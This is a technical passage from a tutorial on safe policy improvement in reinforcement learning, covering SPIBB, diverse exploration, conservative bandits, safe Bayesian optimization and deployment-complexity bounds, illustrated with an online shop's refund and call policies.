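An operator can also reduce the effective horizon by changing fewer decisions, because the weight is 1 wherever the candidate and the logging policy agree. If the shop raises refunds from 2% to 10% at only five of the 50 decisions, the average squared weight is about 4, compared with 1.4 million if it raises them at all 50. The size of a step therefore depends on where the candidate differs from the old policy as well as by how much.

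### Mixing in a capped share of the new policy

The simplest way to limit a step is to fix the new-policy share, α. At each decision, the system follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. With α = 0.5, an action that the old policy chose with probability 0.4 will now be chosen with probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever probability the new policy gives it. Thomas and colleagues describe this as moving at most halfway towards a deterministic choice.

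For a single decision, a mixture that gives the new policy a share α differs from the old policy by α times the full change, so the variance of the estimated difference is α² times as large. A 10% share therefore needs a hundredth of the data for the same tolerance. But its gain or loss is also a tenth as large, so, as with the shop's first stage, the certificate provides little information about the new policy by itself.

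With 50 decisions per complaint, the shop's first step from 2% to 5% refunds corresponds to a share of only about 3%. The operator can avoid such tiny steps by drawing the policy once per trajectory instead of at every decision. If returns lie between 0 and 1, handing 1% of complaints entirely to the new policy can't lower average performance by more than 0.01, so this step stays within the shop's tolerance without a certificate from the log. When the shop later evaluates the new policy on the combined log, no trajectory has a weight above 100, however many decisions it contains.

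The drawback is that the customers in that 1% are subject to an uncertified policy, and the average outcome can hide serious harm to them. Sampling the policy at each decision spreads a small change over everyone. Sampling it once per trajectory exposes a few people to the whole change, which makes sense only when the worst outcome for a single case is acceptable.

Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, to balance the risk of overfitting against the quality of the policies that α allows. An older algorithm, conservative policy iteration, derives a safe mixture from theory, but they found that it needed more trajectories to make one change in their small grid maze than they used in the whole experiment.

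Mixing suits systems with few actions and a short horizon. It also works when the new policy is a black box, because the operator only has to control how often the system follows it. But mixing dilutes good and bad changes equally. If the new policy is excellent for small orders and poor for large ones, following it 20% of the time yields a fifth of the gain on small orders and a fifth of the loss on large ones.

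In best-of-*N* sampling, *N* plays a similar role. A language model drafts *N* answers and a scoring model helps choose which one to return. Raising *N* moves the system further from its original behaviour, *N* = 1. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) computes lower bounds on the improvement for a list of larger values, all valid at once, and picks the value with the highest bound. If none of the bounds is positive, it stays at *N* = 1. The guarantee against doing worse than *N* = 1 is asymptotic, so it is only approximate for a finite sample. With limited data, the rule may also choose a smaller *N* than the one with the highest estimated improvement.

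### Changing the policy only where the log has enough data

A share cap applies the same limit in every situation, although a typical log covers some situations thousands of times and others hardly at all. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a rule, known as SPIBB, that accounts for this difference. If an action appears in the log fewer than a threshold number of times in a given state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action in that state. The remaining probability goes to the action that meets the threshold and has the highest estimated value in a model fitted to the log.

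Suppose the old policy chooses A with probability 70%, B with 20% and C with 10% in some state. The log has hundreds of records of A and B there but only four of C, which is below the threshold of ten. SPIBB keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. The policy can therefore change a lot in this state and not at all in others.

Ordinary methods that learn from a fixed log lack this protection. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, report that even on very small tasks, at least one pair almost always has no records. Methods that trust the fitted model everywhere can then return terrible policies.

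SPIBB's main advantage is on long trajectories. Its guarantee weakens linearly with the horizon if the maximum return stays fixed, whereas importance weighting can need exponentially more data. But the constants in the guarantee are very large. One example is a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where returns are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.95 (each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%) and the error rate is 5%. Reducing the guarantee's uncertainty term to 0.1 would require about 33 million records of a state-action pair before the policy may change there. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used a threshold of 10 in its experiments.

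A threshold of 10 is therefore sensible for finding candidate policies, but it does not come close to certifying them. An operator can use SPIBB to propose candidates and then test them on separate data, at least where the policies differ at few enough decisions for importance weighting to work. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* sets the threshold more formally, using binary search to compute it from the tolerated loss and error rate.

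SPIBB needs care in a staged rollout because its guarantee compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. If the operator applies SPIBB at every stage, the losses tolerated at each stage add up, as they did for the shop.

The other concerns a looser variant that can lower the probability of a poorly documented action but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, yet Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than the original in their experiments and better in most settings. They warn that this may not hold for repeated batches, where it can be better to keep exploring uncertain actions. In the example above, the variant could cut C's probability to zero because of four unlucky records, and the next log would then contain no data on C that could correct the cut.

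*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces the hard threshold with a budget for each state. It multiplies the change in each action's probability by the uncertainty about that action, and limits the total. A candidate policy may therefore change the probability of a well-documented action a lot or that of a poorly documented one a little. Simão and colleagues note that the proven bound is looser, but that the method safely found better policies in tests.

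They also extended both methods to cases in which the old policy's probabilities are unknown, for example because doctors or call-centre staff made the decisions. They estimate the probabilities from the frequencies in the log, which adds a term to the possible loss but reduced performance only slightly in their experiments. In a staged rollout this should matter only at the first stage, because every later policy can record its own probabilities.

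Counting records ignores what the records say. A hundred cases may settle the choice between two actions if one is far better, and leave it open if they are nearly equal. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, keep the old policy where the data do not settle the choice. Their method handles a single decision between two actions, and works as follows:

1. On half of the training data, find the policy with the best estimated performance and every other policy that comes statistically close to it.
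2. For each of these near-optimal policies, abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one.
3. On the other half, choose the best of the resulting policies. Abstaining earns the average outcome of the two actions plus a small bonus.
4. Replace every abstention with the baseline's decision, and test the resulting policy on separate data.

A larger bonus makes the policy abstain more often, which keeps it closer to the baseline. The method tries several bonuses from smallest to largest, divides the error rate among them, and returns the first candidate whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero.

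In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the rate of false approvals stayed at or below the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than the alternatives, which included two versions of Thomas and colleagues' method. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing the policy with the best estimate.

The theory requires each action to have at least some minimum probability in every situation in the log, and the error bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum. For a log with 2% refunds, this factor is 2,500. Abstention therefore seems better suited to later stages, when the log covers both actions well and the remaining decision is which customers should get which action. SPIBB can start from a more uneven log, but it needs states that recur often enough to be counted.

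### Penalising distance from the logging policy

Neither a single share nor a table of counts works well when the system chooses among millions of possible outputs. An alternative is to let the search go anywhere but charge it for moving away. Metelli and colleagues score a candidate by

estimated performance − λ × √(average square of the weights / number of records).

The algorithm improves the candidate on the current batch of data, runs the result to collect a new batch, then repeats. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate, so the permitted step grows without anyone setting a schedule. The value of λ comes from an inequality that requires a finite variance but not a normal distribution. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 4.36 standard errors instead of the 1.64 used under a normal distribution, so the same margin takes about seven times as much data.

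The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. A search engine that fills five places from 20 documents has about 1.9 million possible rankings, and hardly any of them will appear in the log. Ordinary importance weighting treats two rankings that differ only in last place as just as different as two rankings with nothing in common. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) instead compares how much attention each document receives. Users mostly look at the top of a page, so a change there counts for much more than a change at the bottom.

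An example with a single click in the log shows the difference. A method without a penalty puts the clicked document first. A method that penalises differences between whole rankings shows the old ranking 90% of the time and the new one 10%, as a capped share would. The exposure-based penalty produces a single ranking that is close to the old one, with the clicked document slightly higher.

In experiments on three public datasets with simulated clicks, the exposure-based method needed about 125, 350 and 400 logged interactions to match the production ranker. The standard exposure-weighted method without a penalty needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000, so the penalty reduced the data needed by 89% to 97%. The two methods performed almost equally well with very large logs, so the early caution did not visibly reduce performance in the long run. Penalising differences between whole rankings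 pushed the system to copy the particular rankings in the log, and performance was often lower than with no penalty.

These results show that the penalty helps the search, but not that the search's score can certify a ranker. The new rankers were still worse than the production ranker when the log was very small. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to having to estimate the old policy from the log. Their guarantee also assumes that a user's chance of looking at a document depends only on its position. As with Daedalus, the candidate still needs a test on data that the search did not use.

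Evidence from live systems is thinner. Jeunen and Ustimenko used a penalised search to tune recommendations on a video platform with over 160 million monthly users, then ran two-week A/B tests. Maximising a lower bound on the new policy's performance raised the target metric by 0.04% to 0.27%. Maximising a lower bound on the new policy's improvement over the production policy raised it by 0.14% to 0.32%. The intervals overlap and come from separate tests, so they are weak evidence that the second method is better.

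A distance penalty is the natural choice for rankings and other large, structured outputs if the operator knows which differences affect the outcome. With the wrong measure of distance, the system can drift from the old policy in ways that affect the outcome while the measured distance stays small.

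## Choosing what to explore while a certified policy runs

Each stage of a rollout should produce a log that helps certify larger policy changes than the last log did. Running a certified policy doesn't guarantee this. A policy that passed because it resembles its predecessor will mostly take familiar actions, so its log will mostly help certify similar policies. The operator therefore has to decide which actions to explore at each stage, as well as which policy is safe to deploy.

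### Why one policy's log favours similar candidates

Suppose the shop now uses articles, refunds and phone calls, and two policies have passed the test. The refund policy gives refunds in 20% of cases and makes calls in 2%. The call policy gives refunds in 2% and makes calls in 20%. The shop runs the refund policy for 1,000 cases and then considers two candidates that are larger changes, one with 50% refunds and 2% calls, the other with 2% refunds and 50% calls.

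Based on the average squared weight, the log provides about as much information as 640 cases collected by running the bolder refund candidate, but only 78 collected by running the bolder call candidate. The refund candidate is therefore much more likely to pass, even if calls work better. If it passes, the next log will contain even more refunds and still only 2% calls.

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, describe this as an implicit bias towards policies near the deployed one. To counter it, they deploy several certified policies at once.

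### Diverse Exploration

Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Divide the round's trajectories equally among the certified policies, and record which policy produced each one.
2. Put a fifth of each policy's trajectories in the training set and the rest in the test set.
3. Train one candidate on the whole training set, and each of the others on a random resample of it.
4. Set the threshold at a lower confidence bound on the average return of all the test trajectories so far.
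5. Test every candidate and deploy all those that pass. If none passes, keep the current set.

The threshold rises as the deployed policies improve, whereas it stayed fixed in the Daedalus experiments. But the threshold reflects the average of all past policies, so a candidate can pass even when it is worse than the policies now running. The method also never empties its test set, which creates the same dependence between candidates and test data as in Daedalus2.

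The case for dividing trajectories equally among the policies is that the operator doesn't know the next candidates while collecting the data. For any set of candidates, some division of the trajectories would make the variances of their estimates as even as possible. Cohen and colleagues ask how far a given division can be from that ideal. In the worst case, the ideal would give every trajectory to the policy that received the fewest, so the number of misplaced trajectories is the total minus the smallest share. Equal shares minimize this number because they make the smallest share as large as possible. With 40 trajectories and four policies, equal shares misplace at most 30, while running a single policy can misplace all 40.

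This result concerns the distance from the ideal division, which is only a rough guide to how uneven the variances will be. A second theorem shows that the average variance over all candidates is the same as if the operator had picked one of the certified policies at random and run only that. Equal shares therefore spread the available precision more evenly without adding to it. The shop example shows the effect:

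| How the shop collects and weights 1,000 cases | Worth to the 50% refund candidate | Worth to the 50% call candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy only | 640 cases | 78 cases |
| Both policies equally, each case weighted by its own policy's propensity | 140 cases | 140 cases |
| Both policies equally, each case weighted by the average of the two propensities | 390 cases | 390 cases |

The second row corresponds to Cohen and colleagues' method. Its drawback is that 140 cases may be too few to certify either candidate, while the refund policy's log might have certified one. The third row mostly avoids this problem. If the shop assigns customers to the two policies at random, it can treat the log as coming from one policy that refunds in 11% of cases and telephones in 11%. No action is then rare, so no weight is very large. For longer trajectories, the operator would average the policies'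 probabilities of the whole trajectory.

Testing many candidates gives bad ones more chances to pass. Cohen and colleagues handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad policies among those approved. Each candidate gets a p-value, the probability that a policy exactly at the threshold would do at least as well by luck. To limit the rate to 5% with ten candidates, the procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on up to 5%. It approves the last candidate whose p-value is within its limit, along with every candidate ranked before it.

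This is looser than limiting the chance of approving any bad policy, but it suits a method that gives every approved policy an equal share of the trajectories. If on average at most 5% of the approved policies are bad, then on average at most 5% of the trajectories go to bad policies. The standard proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold for tests on a shared log.

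Cohen and colleagues compared their method, Diverse Exploration, with a version that trains, tests and deploys only one candidate per round. The main test was a 4×4 grid in which an agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner in as few steps as possible. Each round had 40 trajectories, and each candidate gave the newly learned policy a 70% share. Over 50 runs, Diverse Exploration took an average of 16 rounds to confirm an optimal policy, compared with 22 for the single-policy version, so it needed 240 fewer trajectories. It succeeded in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version failed in five. The rate of false approvals was well below 5%.

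The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Total return over the whole run was 12% higher on the grid, 5% higher in Mountain Car and 3% higher in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum. In the last two, the new-policy share was only 10%, which left little room for policies to differ. Diverse Exploration logged a wider range of states and actions, but it also tested more candidates per round, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the more varied data.

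The method needs good policies that differ from one another. The grid has many, since two routes of similar length can use different actions in most squares. In a corridor with the goal at one end, where the only choice is to go left or right, all good policies look alike. Cohen and colleagues also found fewer and more similar policies as quality approached the optimum. In such cases the method gains little over the single-policy version. If none of the certified policies ever telephones, running all of them still yields no data on telephoning.

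### A minimum probability for every permitted action

The simplest way to collect data on a neglected action is to give it a small fixed probability, or *floor*, in every situation where the operator permits it. If every action has a probability of at least 2%, no single-decision weight can exceed 50, whatever candidate the operator later proposes.

Designers can sometimes give a new action a probability floor before they have any evidence about it. The shop's first log contained no telephone calls, but the shop used it to certify the 20% refund policy with a lower bound just under 56%, against a threshold of 55%. If the shop switched 1% of all cases to calls and every call failed, the bound would fall by about half a percentage point and stay above the threshold, so the shop could collect its first data on calls without losing the certificate.

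The number of successes lost in a stage is easy to bound. Suppose the shop wants 200 calls, and its ordinary cases succeed 60% of the time. If every call fails, it loses 120 successes. With a 2% floor, the stage takes 10,000 cases and the success rate falls by at most 1.2 percentage points. With a 10% floor, it takes 2,000 cases and the rate can fall by 6 points. The maximum loss is 120 successes either way, so the floor mainly determines how quickly the shop could lose them. Floors on many actions add up, so ten neglected actions at 2% each would use a fifth of all cases.

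### Where to put the extra probability

Companies often guarantee every action a minimum probability by following the existing policy most of the time and choosing uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton (2021) show in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that this explores less than a safety limit allows. They require the logging policy to earn at least a fixed fraction of the existing policy's reward, and then try to make the least likely action as likely as possible.

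In their example, the existing policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the logging policy must earn at least 80% as much. If nobody knows anything about the rewards, all of the reward might come from a single action. Each action must therefore keep at least 80% of its old probability, which means 8%, 24% and 48%. That leaves 20 percentage points to distribute. Zhu and Kveton's "water-filling" method raises the lowest probability until it equals the next lowest, then raises both together, until nothing is left:

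| Logging policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Existing policy 80% of the time, otherwise uniform | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| Existing policy 55% of the time, otherwise uniform | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The third row has as much uniform exploration as the safety requirement permits, but some of it goes to actions that were already common. Zhu and Kveton prove that no policy meeting the requirement can have a higher minimum action probability than water-filling. Their general error bound is inversely proportional to this minimum, so raising it from 20.5% to 26% cuts the data needed for a given bound by 38%. With only two actions, as in the original shop, uniform mixing is already optimal.

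Earlier logs allow more exploration. In another of their examples, the existing policy chooses one of two actions 80% of the time, and the logging policy must earn at least 90% as much. If earlier data show that the favoured action is about twice as good as the other, the best safe design chooses the weaker action 33% of the time. If the favoured action is the worse one, the best design chooses each action half the time. Mixing in 10% uniform exploration would choose the less-used action 23% of the time in either case. Each stage of a rollout produces this kind of data, so the operator can recompute the design after every stage.

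Zhu and Kveton also tested a version for large numbers of actions that predicts each action's reward from its features. In 50 runs with 100 images of handwritten digits as the actions, the safe design never broke the limit and learned almost as well as a design that ignored safety. Uniform mixing was also safe but learned least. *SaVeR* (2024) extends safe data collection for policy evaluation to problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

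Making the rarest action as common as possible makes sense if the next candidate could be anything. But if the operator already has a few promising actions in mind, the simulation by Douglas and colleagues described earlier suggests concentrating on those.

### Sequences that a fixed log almost never contains

Floors work much less well when the useful behaviour is a sequence of actions. With a 2% floor at each of 50 decisions, about 64% of trajectories contain at least one exploratory action, but a particular sequence of five rare actions occurs only about three times in a billion attempts.

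Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, work out how bad this can get. They consider an operator who must choose one logging policy in advance, without knowing how the environment responds, and then learn only from its log. With *A* actions, *S* states and *H* decisions per trajectory, the number of trajectories needed to get within ε of the best possible return is, in the worst case, at least on the order of

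*A*^min(*S* − 1, *H*) / ε².

Their proof adapts a problem like a combination lock. Suppose at each of 20 steps, one of two actions leads to the next step and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last step. A policy that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts. An operator who can change the policy after each attempt needs at most 20 attempts to learn the combination, because each failure reveals the correct action at the step where it happened.

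Among fixed logging policies, choosing actions uniformly at random minimizes the number of trajectories needed here in the worst case, and any other choice increases it. Even if the logging policy is known to be within 2ε of the optimum, getting within ε can take exponentially many trajectories. The problem disappears when each trajectory has only one decision, and it is manageable when either the number of states or the horizon is small. This is a worst-case result, and many real tasks give some sign of progress along the way.

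A staged rollout can escape this bound by using each log to choose the next logging policy. But Daedalus approves a candidate only if its predicted performance exceeds that of every certified policy, and a policy that gets halfway through the lock earns no more than one that fails at the first step. An operator with such a problem would have to deploy some policies for the data they will produce, provided they meet the safety threshold.

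### Paying for exploration out of a surplus

An operator can let the amount of exploration depend on how well the system has done so far, instead of fixing it in advance. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this for bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. Its example is a company that wants to try new website content but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time.

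For the shop, a 10% limit on a 60% success rate means the average success rate since the start must stay at or above 54%. Each ordinary case yields 0.6 successes on average, which adds 0.06 to the budget. A telephone call might fail, so the shop at first counts every call as a failure, which uses 0.54 of the budget. It can therefore make one call for every nine ordinary cases. As evidence accumulates, the shop can replace the assumption of failure with a lower confidence bound on the success rate of calls. Once that bound exceeds 54%, calls no longer use up the budget.

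Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this rule before every decision. It picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours actions that are good or poorly understood. It then computes a lower bound on the budget after that action. If the bound is negative, the algorithm takes the baseline action instead.

This caution adds *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Up to logarithmic factors, the extra regret is at most proportional to the number of alternatives divided by the tolerated loss, so halving the tolerated loss doubles this bound. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Building up the whole budget before exploring is considerably worse, because it multiplies the ordinary regret instead of adding to it.

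*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to actions described by features, so that trying one action gives information about similar ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, and the total reward lost to caution stops growing. In simulations with 100 actions, the algorithm always met the performance limit, while a standard algorithm broke it in a substantial share of the first 1,000 rounds.

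These algorithms can change their behaviour after every case, whereas a staged rollout keeps its policy fixed during a stage. A staged rollout can still use the same accounting, because the surplus certified from earlier stages can limit how much the next one explores. But a limit on the running average becomes weak after a long period of good results. After 10,000 ordinary cases, the shop's rule would allow about 1,100 failed calls in a row, so each stage also needs its own loss limit.

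A second drawback for certification is that, as Zhu and Kveton point out, a bandit algorithm sends less and less traffic to actions that have done poorly, so its log gives imprecise estimates of them. If calls are bad on average but excellent for one group of customers, the log may contain too few calls to that group to certify a policy that telephones only those customers.

Building a budget is also harder when decisions affect later situations. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline policy may not increase the budget immediately. One reason is that earlier exploration may have left the system in a poor state.

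### Working outwards from the certified set

A limit on average performance allows individual trials to go badly. In some applications every trial has to be acceptable, for example when a bad setting would hurt a patient. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed for this case. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and assumes smoothness, meaning that similar settings have similar results.

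Suppose the shop offers vouchers and wants every voucher value it tries to have a success rate of at least 55%. It has tested £10 vouchers and has a lower bound of 61% on their success rate. If changing the value by £1 can't change the success rate by more than one percentage point, every value from £4 to £16 is safe. The shop can certify a £16 voucher without having offered one, which importance weighting can't do. If it then tests £16 and gets a lower bound of 63%, the certified range extends to £24.

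SafeOpt uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to compute a confidence interval for every setting. From the certified settings that might be the best and those near the edge of the certified set that could add new settings to it if they turned out well, it tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge that had to be tested before the set could expand. StageOpt, described in the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), expands the certified set first and then looks for the best setting.

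Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries to find electrode settings that produce strong muscle responses. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could safely reach, while an unrestricted method soon tried unsafe ones.

The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven confidence intervals with rules of thumb, which removes the guarantee. The proven intervals also require an upper limit on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, and engineers have no reliable way to obtain one. In the paper's experiments, a limit that was too low led to significant safety violations. But if the limit is very high, the algorithm may be unable to expand the certified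 set at all, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on a limit on the noise and a limit on how quickly the result can change between settings. For a machine, the second limit may come from physics or a detailed simulation, but a shop has no comparable basis for saying how quickly customers' reactions change with the value of a voucher. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the complexity measure from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, under assumptions of its own. None of these methods helps with choices that have no natural distance between them, such as whether to telephone or send an article.

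When a system makes several decisions in a row, it can enter a state that is harmless in itself but has no safe way out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore certifies a state only if the system can both reach it and leave it safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies a similar rule when the outcomes of actions are partly random.

### Actions too dangerous to try

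All of these methods eventually try the action in question or a very similar one, and for some actions even one attempt is unacceptable. Suppose the shop is considering letting its support system pay out any amount without approval, and a single mistake could cost as much as 10,000 successful cases are worth. A floor of one in 10,000 could then cancel out the value of every ordinary success.

However many stages the loop runs, such an action never appears in its log, so certifying it requires evidence from outside the loop. Smoothness helps only with settings that a chain of safe steps can reach. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm that learns results only to limited accuracy can establish that a setting outside this reachable set is safe, even if it is the best one.

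One possible source is a simulator. Xiao and colleagues note that if the operator can test any action in any state directly, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. Kazerouni and colleagues describe building a simulator from logged data and training a policy in it. They consider this most suitable when data are scarce but people understand the system well, and say the main difficulty is guaranteeing performance despite the simulator's errors. This difficulty is severe for a forbidden action, because a simulator fitted only to the log has no data on that action either. Its predictions about that action must rest on independent knowledge, such as physics, engineering tests or experience with similar systems. Checking the simulator against permitted actions can expose errors, but good results there don't prove it is right about the forbidden one.

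Another option is to test a restricted version of the action. The shop could let the system pay out up to £5, make payments in a copy of the system with no real money, or propose payments that an employee must approve. Each of these provides evidence about a different action from the one the shop wants to certify. Small payments may not attract the fraud that large ones would, and an employee's approval changes which payments customers receive. A log of proposals shows how often the system would make a large payment, and in which cases, but not what would happen afterwards. To certify the full action from this evidence, the operator has to make an assumption about how similar the two versions are and justify it with evidence from outside the log.

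## How many deployments are needed

Preparing and reviewing each new policy takes time, so an operator wants to know the fewest stages needed to get from the first policy to a near-optimal one. Most research on this question does not require a certificate at each stage. The minimums it establishes still apply to certified rollouts, because certification only adds restrictions to the learning procedure, but the algorithms that use the fewest stages may not be safe to use.

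### What deployment complexity counts

Huang and colleagues formalized the question for *linear Markov decision processes*. In such a process, *d* numbers, called features, describe each combination of situation and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and so is the probability of each possible next situation. The operator knows the features but not the weights. An ordinary table of situations and actions is the special case with one feature for each combination.

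An algorithm has *deployment complexity* *K* if, for every process of this kind, it returns a near-optimal policy after *K* deployments with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy is near-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Each deployment may collect at most *N* trajectories. The operator must fix *N* in advance, and *N* may grow only polynomially with *d*, the horizon *H*, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

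Without the limit on *N*, one deployment would always be enough. The operator could choose actions at random until every possible sequence of actions had occurred many times, then use importance weighting to evaluate any policy. With 10 possible actions at each of 100 decisions, there are 10^100 sequences. Nobody could run a deployment that long, so a definition that allowed it would be useless.

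Fixing *N* in advance also rules out a rollout with a few very short stages and one very long one. Huang and colleagues argue that a very short stage makes little sense when preparing a policy takes much longer than running it. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) contrasts a fixed *N* with two looser ways of counting. *Switching cost* is the number of policy changes, and the algorithm can decide to make one after any trajectory. In research on *batches*, the policy can change at only a few checkpoints, but these can be very unevenly spaced.

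### Why later steps stay out of reach

Huang and colleagues prove their lower bounds with a harder version of the combination lock from the previous section. At each step, one of *d* actions leads further into the lock, and the others lead to a dead end. Rewards are the same everywhere until the last step, so the learner can't use them to tell whether it is making progress. The learner has to find the one state near the end of the lock that has a slightly better chance of a good final reward.

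Suppose the learner has worked out the lock as far as some step. To get *L* steps further, a trajectory has to guess right *L* times in a row. Averaged over all possible locks, the chance that any of the *N* trajectories in a stage does so is at most *N*/*d*^*L*, whatever exploration strategy the learner uses. When *L* reaches log_*d*(*NH*), the logarithm of *NH* to base *d*, this chance is only 1/*H*. Each stage therefore extends the known part of the lock by about log_*d*(*NH*) steps, and the number of stages is at least of the order

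*H* / ⌈log_*d*(*NH*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 10 features, 100 decisions and a million trajectories per stage, *NH* is 10⁸, its base-10 logarithm is 8, and the formula gives about 12 stages, up to a constant factor. Under the formal theorem, which has an extra factor of two in the denominator, any algorithm with six or fewer deployments fails on some process with probability at least 18%. On a lock with 10 actions per step, a learner that guessed at random beyond the known part would typically advance five or six steps per stage and need 17 to 20 stages.

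The minimum is much higher if every deployed policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. On the lock, such a policy follows the same route in every trajectory, so each stage can test only one route, even with unlimited data. The number of deployments needed is then of the order *dH*. For 10 features and 100 decisions, the formal theorem shows that more than 445 are needed. A policy that gives every permitted action some probability avoids this limit, which is another reason for the probability floors described in the previous section.

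| Features | Decisions | Trajectories per stage | *H*/⌈log_*d*(*NH*)⌉ | *dH*, for deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 12.5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 billion | 9.1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 million | 25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 111 | 10,000 |

Larger stages help very little. A thousand times as much data per stage lowers the figure only from 12.5 to 9.1. A tenfold longer horizon, on the other hand, raises it almost ninefold. (In the earlier calculation for the online shop, the number of stages grew only with the square root of the horizon, because the shop already knew which policy it wanted to reach.)

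Huang and colleagues give medical treatment as a realistic example. If the first part of a long treatment doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, leaving the hospital with too few cases to learn how to carry out the later parts. They also show that the problem remains when the same rules apply at every step, as in the video game Breakout, where an unskilled player never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. For such processes, the minimum number of deployments is the smaller of *d* and *H*, up to logarithmic factors.

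These are worst cases, and many real tasks are much easier. A shop can usually tell halfway through a complaint whether the customer is getting angrier, and some systems can start a trajectory from a late step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum may fall if the starting situations already cover most of the process. An operator can use the formula as a warning about tasks in which the system must succeed at one step to see the next, but not as a forecast for every task with 100 decisions.

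### Algorithms that need one deployment per decision

The lower bound suggests a strategy that Huang and colleagues call layer-by-layer exploration. The first deployment explores the first decision thoroughly. From its data, the operator learns how to reach a wide variety of situations at the second decision, which the second deployment then explores, and so on. After *H* deployments, the log covers every decision, and the operator can compute a near-optimal policy from it.

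The main difficulty is finding a single policy before a deployment starts that will explore the next decision in all *d* directions. Huang and colleagues use earlier data to estimate which directions each possible policy would explore. They then assemble a mixture of policies that covers every direction, and draw one policy from it for each trajectory. Since the method does not use the rewards, the same log can yield a near-optimal policy for any reward that is linear in the features. An operator could therefore switch to another such reward after the rollout without repeating it.

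The algorithm needs exactly *H* deployments, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. However, the number of trajectories it needs depends on how easily policies can reach the least accessible direction, and grows without limit as that direction becomes harder to reach.

Qiao and Wang later reduced this dependence. They also use *H* deployments, and for small ε they need about *d*²*H*⁵/ε² trajectories in total, regardless of how hard the rarest direction is to reach. They still assume that some policy can reach every direction. Their method also needs a fixed number of trajectories, about *d*⁹*H*³/λ⁴, before the guarantee applies. Here λ measures how well the best exploration policy covers the least accessible direction. The method also has to solve an optimization problem for which they have no efficient algorithm.

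*Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the assumption. Its algorithm runs efficiently and uses at most *H* exploration policies. It scales down the features of combinations that policies rarely reach, so that these cannot dominate the calculation. This is safe because a situation that hardly any policy can reach contributes little to any policy's return. However, the algorithm needs much more data, about *d*¹⁵*H*¹⁵/ε⁵, which Zhang and colleagues list as the main weakness of their result.

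For 10 features and 100 decisions, these formulas require far more data than any real system could collect. λ can be at most 1/*d*, so the fixed part of Qiao and Wang's data requirement is at least 10¹⁹ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. For Zhang and colleagues, *d*¹⁵*H*¹⁵ alone is 10⁴⁵. Both formulas are polynomial, as the definition requires. They come from worst-case proofs, so the algorithms might need much less data in practice. The theory establishes how the number of deployments grows with the horizon, but it doesn't show that so few would be enough with a realistic amount of data.

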